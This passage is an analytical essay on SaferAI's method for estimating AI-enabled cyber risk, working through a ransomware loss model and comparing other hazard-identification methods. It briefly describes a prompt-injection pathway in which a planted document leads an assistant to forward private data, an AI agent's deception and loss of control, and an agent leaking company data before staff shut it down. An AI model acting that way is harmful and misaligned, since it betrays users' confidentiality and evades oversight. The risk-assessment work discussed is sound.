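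The experts may also have accepted SaferAI's draft list of scenarios too readily. The team raises a similar concern about the specialists who reviewed its finished baseline models, since reviewers' estimates may drift towards the numbers they are shown. A draft list could influence experts in the same way, because it is easier to comment on the nine attacks listed than to think of others.

### Attacks without a history

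Experts have suggested attacks that the selection left out. The methodology paper mentions an attack in which the actor, target and vector are all new, such as an AI agent using AI worms against autonomous vehicles. Murray and colleagues concede that their selection "had a bias toward more historically common scenarios". They think this bias might be justified over the next 12 months, because novel scenarios are probably a fairly small part of the risk in that period.

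This defence is reasonable for average losses. Cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year by the estimate SaferAI cites, so a new kind of attack would have to grow very quickly to make up much of the total within a year. But SaferAI doesn't estimate what share of the total comes from novel attacks. It also says that its method probably underestimates total risk when rare, extremely costly events account for much of the harm, and a novel attack could be such an event.

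The defence is also hard to reconcile with other claims in the two papers. Murray and colleagues say their methodology is designed to "exhaustively map out all possible risk scenarios", which nine historically familiar scenarios cannot do. They also acknowledge in the cyber report that entirely novel threats would require a different modelling approach.

They also use the same nine scenarios to estimate the risk from a hypothetical AI that can reliably solve every task in their chosen benchmarks. If that AI is more than a year away, the 12-month argument doesn't apply. If it arrives sooner, attackers may also be able to carry out novel attacks sooner.

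## Splitting a scenario into steps and calculating its risk

The cyber report works through scenario 5 in more detail than its other eight scenarios. In it, a group of about ten people uses ransomware against a small firm with yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The group rents the ransomware from a larger gang for roughly a fifth of each ransom. It gets in through known flaws in the firm's internet-facing systems, such as an outdated remote-login server. The group steals the firm's data as well as encrypting it, so it can threaten both to withhold the key and to publish the copies, a tactic known as double extortion.

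To turn this description into an annual loss, Murray and colleagues multiply four numbers:

R = N × A × P × D,

where N is the number of groups, A the attempts each group makes per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D the damage from each success. The baseline values are 10 groups, 200 attempts, a 6.4 per cent chance of success and $0.8 million of damage. Ten groups making 200 attempts each make 2,000 attempts a year. At 6.4 per cent, 128 of them succeed. At $0.8 million each, the annual loss is $102.4 million, which the report gives as $102 million.

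Keeping N and A separate allows the model to distinguish between two possible effects of AI, bringing new groups into the business and letting existing groups work faster.

### Where the four numbers come from

Nobody keeps a register of ransomware groups by size and method, so SaferAI gets its estimate of ten groups by narrowing down a larger total. It starts with about 700 "affiliates", the individuals and groups that rent ransomware, and assumes that 200 of them are ten-person groups. It then assumes that 40 per cent of those (80) attack firms of this size, that 40 per cent of the 80 (32) use double extortion, and that 29 per cent of the 32 break in through software flaws. That leaves about nine groups, which SaferAI rounds to ten.

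Any of these filters could be badly wrong. Several sources found stolen data in more than 80 per cent of ransomware cases, though some of those cases may not have also involved encryption. SaferAI used 40 per cent for double extortion because it was the most directly usable figure. If the true share were 80 per cent, the number of groups and the annual loss would both double. SaferAI's range for the number of groups is 1 to 40.

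The last filter removes about 22 groups that extort similar firms but break in by other means, such as stolen passwords. Some of their damage may be counted in scenario 3, which includes a rough allowance for ransomware attacks that follow the sale of stolen passwords. The rest is outside the nine scenarios.

SaferAI counts an attempt as starting when the group tries to exploit a flaw in a particular firm's system, so scanning the internet for vulnerable firms doesn't count. One of its sources put worldwide ransomware attempts in 2022 at 493 million, which by SaferAI's calculation would mean 160,000 a year for every person in the ransomware trade.

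Using its own definition, SaferAI estimated in three ways how many attempts a group makes a year. Counting working days suggests that a ten-person group could manage about 150. Working back from reported victims gives 350, and from the income a group would need to stay together, 400. SaferAI chose 200, giving the most weight to the working-days estimate.

The two higher estimates are both based on about 10 per cent of attempts succeeding, but the model later calculates a success rate of 6.4 per cent, which would have raised them to about 550 and 625. The data on victims implied about 35 successful attacks per group per year, compared with about 13 in the finished model. If those data are reliable, the baseline may be too low.

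The damage consists of recovery costs and ransom. Recovery, including lost business, costs the average victim $650,000. The average ransom is $550,000, but only about 30 per cent of victims pay, so the expected ransom is $165,000. The total is $815,000, which SaferAI rounds to $0.8 million.

SaferAI checks the ransoms implied by the model against actual payments. Each group in the model takes about $2.1 million a year. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the trade earned at that rate, victims would pay about $600 million a year. The analytics firm Chainalysis put actual payments in 2024 at $813 million. The two totals are reasonably close, but the check does not cover recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the modelled loss.

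### The stages of the attack

The 6.4 per cent comes from splitting the attack into stages. SaferAI takes these stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour. The catalogue lists 14 "tactics", which are aims an attacker may pursue, and many techniques for achieving each one. A tactic becomes a stage in the model only if failing at it would end the attack.

The ransomware model leaves out three tactics. Keeping long-term access to the network is omitted because a fast-moving group can do without it. Evading defences matters a great deal, but the estimates for the other stages already account for detection, so including it separately would count it twice. Stealing passwords overlaps with gaining administrator rights. The model gives two more tactics, finding a vulnerable firm and preparing the tools, a probability of 100 per cent because an attempt begins only after the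 group has done both. Poor preparation should be modelled as fewer attempts or lower odds of success at later stages.

Nine uncertain stages remain. The ranges in the table run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Stage | What the group must do | Most likely value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Get in through the flaw | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution | Run its own code on the firm's machines | 50% | 20–90% |
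| Privilege escalation | Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Discovery | Find the valuable data and the backups | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral movement | Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection | Gather data worth stealing | 90% | 75–95% |
| Command and control | Stay in contact with its software inside the network | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration | Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
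| Impact | Encrypt the files | 80% | 60–90% |

The probability of success is the product of the most likely values:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.064.

The group has at least an even chance at every stage, yet only about one attempt in 16 gets through all nine.

Each percentage assumes that the group has already passed the earlier stages. The 65 per cent for lateral movement, for example, is the chance for a group that has administrator rights, and a group without them would do much worse. In symbols,

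P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁),

where sᵢ means success at stage i and the bar means "given". This is why SaferAI can multiply the figures without claiming that the stages are independent of one another. It does need the experts to keep the condition in mind for every estimate.

SaferAI applies the 30 per cent payment rate only to the ransom, rather than making payment one of the nine stages. If payment were a stage, the success rate would fall to 1.9 per cent, and the model would leave out every firm that refused to pay but still spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on recovery.

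### What happens when one number changes

Suppose the group gets better at running its code undetected, and its chance of success at the execution step rises from 50 to 60 per cent. This multiplies the overall success rate by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, raising it from 6.4 to 7.7 per cent. The group now succeeds in about 153 attempts instead of 128, and the annual loss rises from $102 million to $123 million.

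An increase of ten percentage points in the chance of success adds less to the loss at an easier stage. If the chance of success at collection rises from 90 to 100 per cent, the loss increases by only a ninth, to about $114 million. An analyst looking for where AI could do most harm should therefore start with the stages where attackers now tend to fail.

SaferAI re-estimated the risk model for the best AI available in October 2025 and for a hypothetical AI that can solve every task in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws for a model to detect, exploit or repair. SaferAI's estimates here are the most likely values, which it obtained by having a language model play the part of several security experts.

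| Factor | No AI help | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Impact | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Victims who pay | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |
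| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 215 | 250 |

The four stages missing from this table have baselines of 85 per cent or more, and SaferAI doesn't seek new estimates for such stages because they have little room to rise. (The ransom figures with AI appear to cover only victims who pay, so the table compares them with $550,000 rather than $165,000.)

With those four stages held at their baselines, multiplying the most likely values gives a success rate of about 10 per cent for the AI of October 2025 and 13 per cent for the hypothetical one. The annual loss is about $250 million for the first and $560 million for the second. With the October 2025 AI, the success rate rises by 63 per cent, the number of groups by 20 per cent, the damage by 12 per cent and the attempts by 8 per cent, so most of the extra loss comes from attacks that would otherwise have failed.

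That arithmetic helps show which factors change, but Murray and colleagues calculate their results with a simulation because they consider it statistically unsound to combine most likely values across experts and factors. The simulation gives a very different success rate.

### When to stop splitting

An analyst could divide the nine stages almost indefinitely, for example by estimating "initial access" separately for each brand of firewall. The methodology paper's main rule is to keep splitting until an expert can estimate each part and the parts show each way AI might help.

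The cyber report adds four tests for breaking a stage into techniques:

- AI should make a meaningfully different contribution to the different techniques.
- The techniques should be essential to the scenario.
- The analyst should know enough about how the attacker proceeds. For a state's hackers, whose methods are often secret, the report usually keeps to whole stages.
- The stage should be a possible bottleneck. If attackers nearly always succeed at it, more detail will hardly change the result.

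SaferAI used these tests to split only one stage of the ransomware model, "Impact", which in the ATT&CK catalogue includes both encrypting the files and extorting the money. SaferAI thought a language model could do little to help with encryption but might help a criminal negotiate, so it estimated the two separately. The figure for extortion is the share of victims who pay, 30 per cent.

The methodology paper also warns against including optional steps and steps whose failure an earlier step already covers. Adding either makes the attack look harder than it is, because every extra probability below 100 per cent reduces the product.

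### AND, OR and CHOICE

When an analyst splits a stage into techniques, SaferAI uses three rules to combine their chances of success. The examples below all use two techniques, with invented chances of success of 50 and 40 per cent.

AND applies when the attacker needs every technique. To find what is worth stealing, a group may have to locate both the firm's other computers and its shared folders. The formula is the one already used for the stages:

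P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ.

With the two invented figures, P = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

OR applies when any one technique is enough and the attacker can try them all. To gain administrator rights, a group can exploit a flaw in the operating system or steal a password from a computer's memory, and if the first fails it can try the second. It fails only if everything fails, so

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ).

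Here P = 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70.

This formula assumes the techniques succeed or fail independently. If the same monitoring software stops both, a group that fails at the first will probably fail at the second too. In the extreme case, where the second technique never works unless the first does, P is only 0.50. The formula also has no leak term, the usual allowance for techniques the analyst has not listed.

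CHOICE applies when any technique is enough but the attacker can try only one. The example Murray and colleagues give is a thief who could smuggle data out through disguised internet traffic or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, and who can't use both because of the risk of exposure. They define the rule in words, but the formula follows from basic probability. If the attacker picks technique j with probability wⱼ, and these probabilities add up to 1, then

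P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ.

An attacker who picks each technique half the time has P = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45, and one who always picks the better technique has P = 0.50.

The same two techniques can therefore give a success rate anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent. In this example, an analyst who mistakes a CHOICE for an OR, because they don't realise that a failed first try would alert the victim, overstates the risk by more than half. Better estimates for each technique would not correct this error.

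### From single numbers to distributions

The execution stage shows why SaferAI doesn't simply multiply best guesses. With the AI of October 2025, the stage's most likely value is 61 per cent, with a range from 10 to 92 per cent. The range extends much further below 61 than above it, so the average is probably lower than 61. Several other stages are skewed the same way, and multiplying them compounds the difference. Multiplying the most likely values gave a success rate of about 10 per cent, whereas the most common result in SaferAI's simulation is 1.6 per cent, with a range from 0.4 to 15 per cent.

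The simulation starts with the experts' answers. Each expert gives a best guess and a plausible range for every factor, and SaferAI fits a curve to them. For probabilities it uses the beta distribution, a flexible curve that can't go below 0 or above 100 per cent. For quantities with no natural ceiling it uses the PERT distribution, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b, and whose mean is

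μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6.

Suppose the curve for the number of groups peaks at 10 and runs from almost 0 to 56 (the limits are invented). The mean is then (0 + 4 × 10 + 56)/6, or 16. Using only the most likely value would underestimate the expected number of groups by more than a third.

These curves show how unsure an expert is about an average, not how much individual attacks vary. SaferAI's range for recovery costs, $0.3 million to $1.5 million, is for the typical victim, and an unlucky firm could lose far more.

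Monte Carlo simulation combines the curves. For each sample, the program picks an expert at random, draws one value for each factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values as in the risk equation. One sample might have 6 groups, 150 attempts, a 3 per cent success rate and $0.7 million of damage, for a loss of $19 million. Another might have 25 groups, 300 attempts, a 12 per cent success rate and $1.2 million of damage, for a loss of $1.08 billion. SaferAI drew 100,000 samples for this scenario and used the spread of the results as its estimate of the uncertainty.

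Each draw comes from a single expert because an expert's estimates are correlated. Someone who thinks AI greatly helps criminals will probably give high values for many factors. If the program combined one expert's estimate of the number of groups with another's estimate of the success rate, high values would often be paired with low ones and the final range would be too narrow.

For the AI of October 2025, the simulated annual loss has a 5th percentile of $8.8 million and a 95th percentile of $1.75 billion, a two-hundredfold difference. The most likely value is $103 million. This is the peak of a skewed distribution, so it isn't directly comparable to the $102 million baseline, which is a product of single values. To measure uplift, the cyber report compares the average of the simulation with AI to the average of a simulated baseline, and by that measure AI increases the risk in this scenario.

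### Why SaferAI uses a Bayesian network

SaferAI represents the whole model as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the second depends on the first. Each quantity has a set of probabilities that depend on the values of the quantities with arrows pointing to it.

The ransomware model takes two benchmark scores as inputs. The BountyBench score affects initial access, execution, privilege escalation, the number of groups and the number of attempts. The Cybench score affects lateral movement, encryption, the share of victims who pay and both kinds of damage. When a developer releases a better AI model, an analyst can enter its scores and recalculate the risk without consulting the experts again.

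Murray and colleagues also considered fault trees and Markov models. Fault trees, which trace a bad outcome back to its possible causes, are easy to read but handle causes shared by several steps less well. Markov models, which describe how a system changes from one state to another, need numbers that researchers can rarely observe. A Bayesian network can include parts of a fault tree and can also represent a shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, with arrows from it to several steps.

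SaferAI's published network uses little of this flexibility. Once an analyst has fixed the benchmark scores, the network repeats the multiplication already described for each draw. It can't calculate the chance of success at one stage given success at another, as a complete network could. Its main advantage for now is that it shows the assumptions and lets analysts relax them later.

### How fine the steps should be

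With fine steps, an expert can answer "Can this group gain administrator rights?" instead of "Can this group extort this firm?", which is harder because it involves many judgements at once. Fine steps also show where an attack is most likely to fail, which helps a defender decide where to spend money. Benchmarks usually test narrow skills, so they are easier to match to narrow steps.

Even a finer step can be poorly matched to its benchmark. SaferAI separated extortion from encryption because AI might help with negotiating, but neither of its benchmarks tests negotiation. It used Cybench for both steps, reasoning that the benchmark's cryptography tasks give some indication of encryption quality, which might affect whether victims pay. SaferAI acknowledges that this is not ideal.

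According to the methodology paper, a more basic drawback of estimating named techniques is that experts can count only the ones on the list. If they estimate a whole stage instead, they can draw on what they know about how often attackers succeed by any means.

Splitting a step into techniques can lower its estimated probability by leaving some methods out. SaferAI, for example, kept lateral movement as a single step, at 65 per cent. Suppose an analyst splits it into two techniques, logging in to other machines with a stolen password and exploiting flaws in them, and experts give these 40 and 30 per cent (invented figures). Combined with OR, they give 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58 per cent. The missing seven points could belong to methods that the experts considered when estimating the whole step but that nobody listed. The more detailed model looks more rigorous, but it leaves out those methods.

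Naming techniques can also lead an analyst to one they had overlooked, so splitting may sometimes make the list more complete. But that benefit comes from searching for techniques, which an analyst can do while still estimating the stage as a whole.

Splitting a scenario into fine steps can also produce an incoherent attack. One expert may imagine a slow, stealthy group when estimating execution, while another imagines a fast, noisy one when estimating exfiltration. Both estimates may be sensible, but their product may not describe any possible attack. A broader question avoids this because every expert estimates the same outcome, however they imagine the attack unfolding.

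SaferAI could have mapped every route through one specific computer network, as an attack tree does. It decided against this because no single network is typical of small firms, data on specific set-ups are scarce, and experts would have had too many estimates to make. Estimating whole stages is a sensible compromise for a first attempt, but it is hard for the experts because a group may need to spread from machine to machine a dozen times, and the expert has to combine all of those attempts into one percentage.

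### Every stage is necessary

The model counts an attack as a success only if the group passes all nine stages, and it assigns no loss to attacks that fail partway. On the baseline figures, about 8 per cent of attempts get as far as sending the data out, and a fifth of those then fail to encrypt the files. As a result, the model records no damage from about 32 attacks a year in which criminals hold a firm's private data.

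Those firms would certainly disagree, because the group can still threaten to publish the data. Murray and colleagues note that the Cl0p ransomware gang increasingly relies on stolen data alone. They also list theft without encryption, and encryption without theft, among the factors that affect an attack's cost. The survey behind their recovery figure may include some partial attacks, but the model multiplies that figure only by complete successes. For this scenario, the assumption almost certainly makes the estimated loss too low.

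Recording only a yes or no at each stage hides other differences too. A group might get in but leave traces that make later detection more likely, and the model does not distinguish it from a group that left none. SaferAI made these simplifications to keep the number of estimates manageable, and says future work should represent partial success explicitly.

### More success does not attract more attackers

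In the risk equation, the number of groups doesn't depend on the success rate. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals would normally take them up, but Murray and colleagues say the model doesn't measure this relationship.

In the earlier example, the rise in execution from 50 to 60 per cent increased the success rate by a fifth and brought the loss to $123 million. If the number of groups also grew by a fifth, from 10 to 12, the loss would be $147 million. That is $45 million above the baseline, more than twice the $20 million increase that the equation gives when the number of groups stays at 10.

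The uplift estimates capture some of this effect indirectly, because experts estimate the number of groups for each level of AI and can allow for the higher profits it would bring. But they have to guess those profits, because the success rate isn't known until the program has combined all the stages.

A higher success rate could also reduce the number of attempts, because attempts that get further take longer. SaferAI's working-day calculation assumes that half of all attempts fail after one day, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed, for an average of 4.25 days. If better tools moved ten attempts in every hundred from the one-day category to the ten-day category, the average would rise to 5.15 days, and the same group would have time for about 17 per cent fewer attempts. AI might speed up the work enough to cancel this out, but if an expert raised both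 the success rate and the number of attempts, the equation would not show any conflict between them.

The calculation also omits defenders' reactions. A wave of successful attacks would presumably lead firms to buy better backups and police to pursue the gangs. SaferAI left these reactions out, reasoning that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That assumption is reasonable for the first few months after a new model appears, but less so over the full year that the equation covers.

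## Other ways of deriving pathways to harm

SaferAI builds its cyber scenarios from lists of known attackers, targets and types of attack, so the scenarios are unlikely to include a danger that fits none of the lists. Other researchers start from the AI system itself, a few feared catastrophes, records of past attacks, or a map of who controls what inside an organisation, and the choice of starting point affects which hazards they find and which they miss.

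The dental supplier example is a simple way to compare these methods. The analyst missed that criminals could get in through the company that runs the supplier's payroll, and a good method of risk identification should make an analyst likely to notice that route.

### Fault trees, event trees and bow-ties

Most of the proposals borrow from three kinds of diagram that safety engineers have long used, and which Touzet and colleagues review for use on AI. One is the fault tree. The analyst writes the harm at the top and works backwards to its possible causes, joining them with AND or OR, as SaferAI does with attack techniques.

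For the dental supplier, the harm at the top is the theft of customer records. An OR below it joins two causes, a break-in through a software flaw and a break-in with a stolen password. The first requires an unrepaired flaw AND a group able to find it. The second requires a stolen password AND a login page that needs only a password.

The analyst can read the "minimal cut sets" off the tree. These are the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the harm, in this example {unrepaired flaw, capable group} and {stolen password, no second check}. The firm can block a set by removing any one member, so a second check at login would stop thefts that rely on a password alone. Touzet and colleagues suggest using cut sets to decide which parts of a scenario to quantify first.

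An event tree starts from one event and works forwards. Suppose the AI model finds a flaw in the login page. Does the firm repair it in time? If not, does its monitoring catch the intruders? If not, does the firm have working backups? The answers lead to one of four outcomes, ranging from no break-in to a locked network that the firm cannot restore. The probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities along its branch. If repair fails 20 per cent of the time, monitoring 50 per cent and backups 40 per cent (invented figures), the worst outcome has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 4 per cent.

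SaferAI's nine-stage ransomware model is in effect a single branch of an event tree. A full tree would add a branch, with its own estimated loss, for criminals who steal the data but fail to encrypt the files.

A bow-tie diagram has a critical event in the middle, a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right. The analyst also marks the barriers that could stop the event or limit the damage. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the critical event is that people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. One barrier on the left is red teaming, which might reveal the agent's deceptive behaviour beforehand. On the right, an internationally coordinated shutdown might stop the agent from acquiring more resources.

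The payroll company appears in these diagrams only if the analyst thinks to add it. Working backwards probably makes that more likely, because the analyst asks how else someone could get these records, which is a question about the firm, and a list of everyone with access would answer much of it. An analyst who works forwards from a flaw in the login page has no reason to think about payroll.

### Starting from the AI system

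*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the AI system and works outwards to society. It adapts a method that nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of accidents that damage a reactor's core. The paper gives up some depth for breadth, on the view that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

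The people carrying out the assessment work through a taxonomy of hazards with four broad categories:

- capabilities, such as planning;
- domain knowledge, such as knowledge of cybersecurity or biology;
- affordances, meaning the inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system act, such as internet access;
- impact domains, meaning the individuals, institutions or parts of the natural world that suffer the harm.

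Each category divides into groups, the groups into aspects, the aspects into clusters of hazards, and the clusters into individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues derived the top three levels by asking what any AI system needs in order to perceive, reason about and affect its surroundings, and intend them to be comprehensive. The two lowest levels contain only examples, so assessors must add the hazards that apply to their own system, drawing on experts, incident records and existing catalogues such as the AI Risk Repository.

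The taxonomy therefore suggests where to look for hazards, but people still have to find them. Wisakanto and colleagues provide some exercises for this. Assessors take one aspect at a time, hold the rest fixed, and imagine that aspect at the highest level plausible for the system. They consider what could go wrong if the system is very good at something as well as if it fails. For example, a system that plans well but understands side effects poorly might competently carry out a dangerous plan. In deeper versions of the assessment, they also examine pairs of aspects, because a system with both security knowledge and privileged network access may be dangerous in ways that neither would suggest alone.

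The assessors then trace a pathway from the system to a harm. One example in the paper concerns an AI assistant that answers questions using a store of documents and can add documents to the store:

1. The starting point is the assistant's ability to take in documents from outside.
2. This creates a hazard, because someone could slip in a document containing false information or hidden instructions.
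3. The assistant adds the document to its store.
4. Later it retrieves the document while answering a routine question and follows the instructions.
5. It forwards private data to someone who should not have it.
6. The harm is a breach of confidentiality.

An assessor could trace the same pathway backwards from the breach. Wisakanto and colleagues took the hazard from a catalogue of AI agent failures that Microsoft published in 2025, rather than discovering it themselves.

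They also list "propagation operators", which are ways a harm can grow or change as it moves through society. In a medical example, a diagnostic system makes errors that fall mostly on one group of patients. The small harms add up as doctors use the system more (accrual). Other hospitals adopt similar models, which make the same errors (correlation). Medical practice adapts to the systems (entrainment), and the result is a public health problem that an assessor would mostly miss by looking only at one system's error rate.

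The operators are among these proposals' more promising tools for identifying risks, because applying them to a known hazard can produce pathways that nobody has written down. But biased medical software is a familiar worry, so this example doesn't show the operators finding anything new.

### Scoring the scenarios, and having too many

For likelihood, Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified formula:

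P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse).

With invented values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the probability is 0.16, or about one in six. The assessor records one of nine broad bands instead of the exact figure, because Wisakanto and colleagues think exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be falsely precise. The highest band runs from odds of 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. Severity has six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, defined by measures such as deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. A table converts each of the 54 combinations of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

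Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to estimate each step of a pathway and offer the formula only as an illustration, so Murray and colleagues overstate the difference when they contrast the formula with SaferAI's practice of estimating every step. A more obvious limit is that the formula assumes misuse, so an accident with no threat actor would need different factors.

The final report card gives the highest risk level found in each part of the taxonomy, and if assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, the highest estimate is used. This prevents averaging from hiding a severe risk. But a system with one level 7 scenario gets the same headline score as a system with fifty, although a separate table counts the scenarios. Omitting a hazard changes the headline score only if that hazard is worse than everything already listed. SaferAI instead calculates a total in dollars,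 which is too low if any harmful scenario is left out.

SaferAI's main objection is that the method leads to a "potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios". A hypothetical system with 30 aspects would have 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs to examine, and considering both success and failure for each pair would double the work.

Wisakanto and colleagues offer shallower versions of the assessment for teams with less time, and they tell assessors to concentrate on the most severe threats. At that early stage, assessors judge severity partly from the literature and from "prominent threat models". They are therefore more likely to select familiar dangers than unfamiliar ones, as they are under SaferAI's rule favouring historically common attacks. Assessors also decide when they have searched an aspect enough. A team could therefore start with a very broad taxonomy and still end up with the usual scenarios.

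It is hard to say whether this happens in practice. Wisakanto and colleagues left case studies of real systems for later, and the spreadsheet that implements their method was still in early user testing. Expert reviewers liked the approach, but the paper reports no hazard that assessors found only because of the taxonomy. Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that the ready-made categories and examples may narrow assessors' thinking, and that the method cannot fully address risks nobody has imagined.

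### Starting from feared catastrophes

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) starts from six dangers that people already discuss: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. Chin chose the first three because leading developers typically test for the relevant capabilities, and the other three because people increasingly take them seriously and they differ from one another in kind.

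Chin describes each risk on seven dimensions. The last column of the table gives his profile for weapons of mass destruction.

| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate or accidental harm | Deliberate |
| Competency | AI that succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful | Succeeds |
| Entity | Humans, AI or both as the source of the risk | Humans |
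| Polarity | A single agent, or several interacting | Single |
| Linearity | A direct chain of causes, or feedback loops and cascades | Direct chain |
| Reach | Harm mostly to those involved, or to outsiders too | Mostly those involved |
| Order | A first effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect | First effect |

He then maps a pathway in words and flowcharts, without probabilities. For these weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The profile suggests general precautions. For instance, because the harm is deliberate, a developer should check who its customers are.

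Some of the labels are debatable, so two analysts could easily give the same risk different profiles. For example, Chin defines "reach" by whether the harm extends beyond those directly involved in the activity, and most victims of a chemical attack would not have been involved in it.

Chin says the dimensions support systematic risk identification, but he applies them to six risks he has already chosen and adds no others. The dimensions could be used to look for new risks. Six of them have two options and one has three, which makes 2⁶ × 3 = 192 possible profiles, and an analyst could pick a profile that matches no known risk and ask what would fit it. For example, changing the weapons profile from deliberate to accidental, and from success to failure, might suggest a laboratory accident caused by an AI's bad safety advice.

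Two other models each start from a single outcome. In Luca Righetti's 2025 model of bioterrorism, as Murray and colleagues summarise it, that outcome is an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. Righetti supposes a test shows that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza. He then uses historical studies, forecasts and expert judgement to estimate how much more likely the epidemic would become and how much damage it would do. John Halstead and Righetti apply a similar approach to cyber risk, starting from a destructive computer worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine.

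Models like these partly address the objection that capability is not risk, because they connect a test result to a probability and an amount of damage. But the analyst chooses which harm to model at the start, so if the same AI assistance mattered more for another kind of harm, readers could not tell from the estimate.

### Starting from recorded attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose categories of attack SaferAI adapted, start from what attackers have already done. According to Murray and colleagues, the DeepMind team drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI. The team used these to choose representative attacks and divided them into steps using the Cyber Kill Chain, a list of attack stages from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Experts then helped the team find the "bottlenecks", the steps that take at least 10 per cent of the attacker's total resources.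 Finally, the team measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps.

Suppose extorting the dental supplier takes $10,000 worth of work (the figures are invented): $5,000 to find and exploit a flaw, $3,000 to move through the network, $1,500 to negotiate the ransom and $500 to choose the victim. Every step except choosing the victim is a bottleneck. An AI model that halves the cost of finding and exploiting the flaw saves the group $2,500, while one that halves the cost of choosing the victim saves only $250.

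The 10 per cent rule focuses on the steps where AI saves attackers the most per attack, but it could hide a change in the scale of attacks. Choosing one victim costs little, but an AI model that automatically assessed every dental supplier in the country might let the group attack many more of them. SaferAI puts more weight on the likelihood of each step than on its cost, partly because it thinks likelihood is easier to apply to other kinds of risk.

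Incident records are a good way to find pathways that an analyst has forgotten. If criminals have often reached firms through their suppliers, the payroll route will be in the records even if nobody on the team thinks of it. The records can't include attacks that nobody has tried or that went unnoticed. The method ranks the steps of known attacks, and Murray and colleagues describe no stage for finding new kinds.

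### Starting from who controls what

For risks that arise from feedback loops and cascades, Chin recommends system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). *From Silos to Systems* (2024) traces it to the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people, machines and surroundings. On this view an accident can happen even though every part works as designed. STPA has four stages:

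1. The analyst lists the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. (In STPA, a hazard is a dangerous state of the whole system, which is narrower than a source of possible harm.)
2. The analyst draws a map showing who or what gives instructions to whom, and what feedback comes back. The controllers can be people, teams or computer programs.
3. For each instruction, or "control action", the analyst asks how it could be unsafe. Someone might fail to give it, give it when they shouldn't, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keep it in force for the wrong length of time.
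4. The analyst asks why each of those things might happen.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies these stages to an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research. The losses include the company's intellectual property, and the hazard Mylius studies is that the agent sends confidential data to outsiders. One of the control actions is to shut the agent down. The team responsible for safeguards might fail to shut it down when data is leaking, shut it down when nothing is wrong, act too late, or keep it off for too long.

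Mylius then asks why the team might act too late. In his scenario, the team detects an attempted leak while the agent is working on a high-priority project. The company wants the project finished, and the security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown. The team persuades itself that closer monitoring will be enough, and the data leaks even though all the equipment works.

Mylius took the hazard from a list of 18 in an existing threat model, based on an earlier sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use). His analysis added causes, including organisational ones such as the security staff's lack of authority. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so improving on it is a fairly easy test. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes, and he did not compare STPA with an ordinary brainstorming session of the same length.

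Even so, the added causes matter, because neither a test of the agent's abilities nor SaferAI's breakdown of an attack into stages would reveal that the security staff can be overruled. Mylius also reports a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to look for weaknesses in the reliability of a service. Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known earlier about the defects they found. The study did not concern AI risk, but it suggests that STPA can find real problems with modest effort.

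STPA would probably help with the dental supplier, too. The payroll company belongs on the map because it has access to the firm's systems. Once it is there, the questions about control actions quickly lead the analyst to dangers such as the firm never withdrawing that access. An analyst who leaves the payroll company off the map will still miss the danger, but the firm can check the map against its contracts and user accounts. It has nothing comparable for checking a list of possible attacks.

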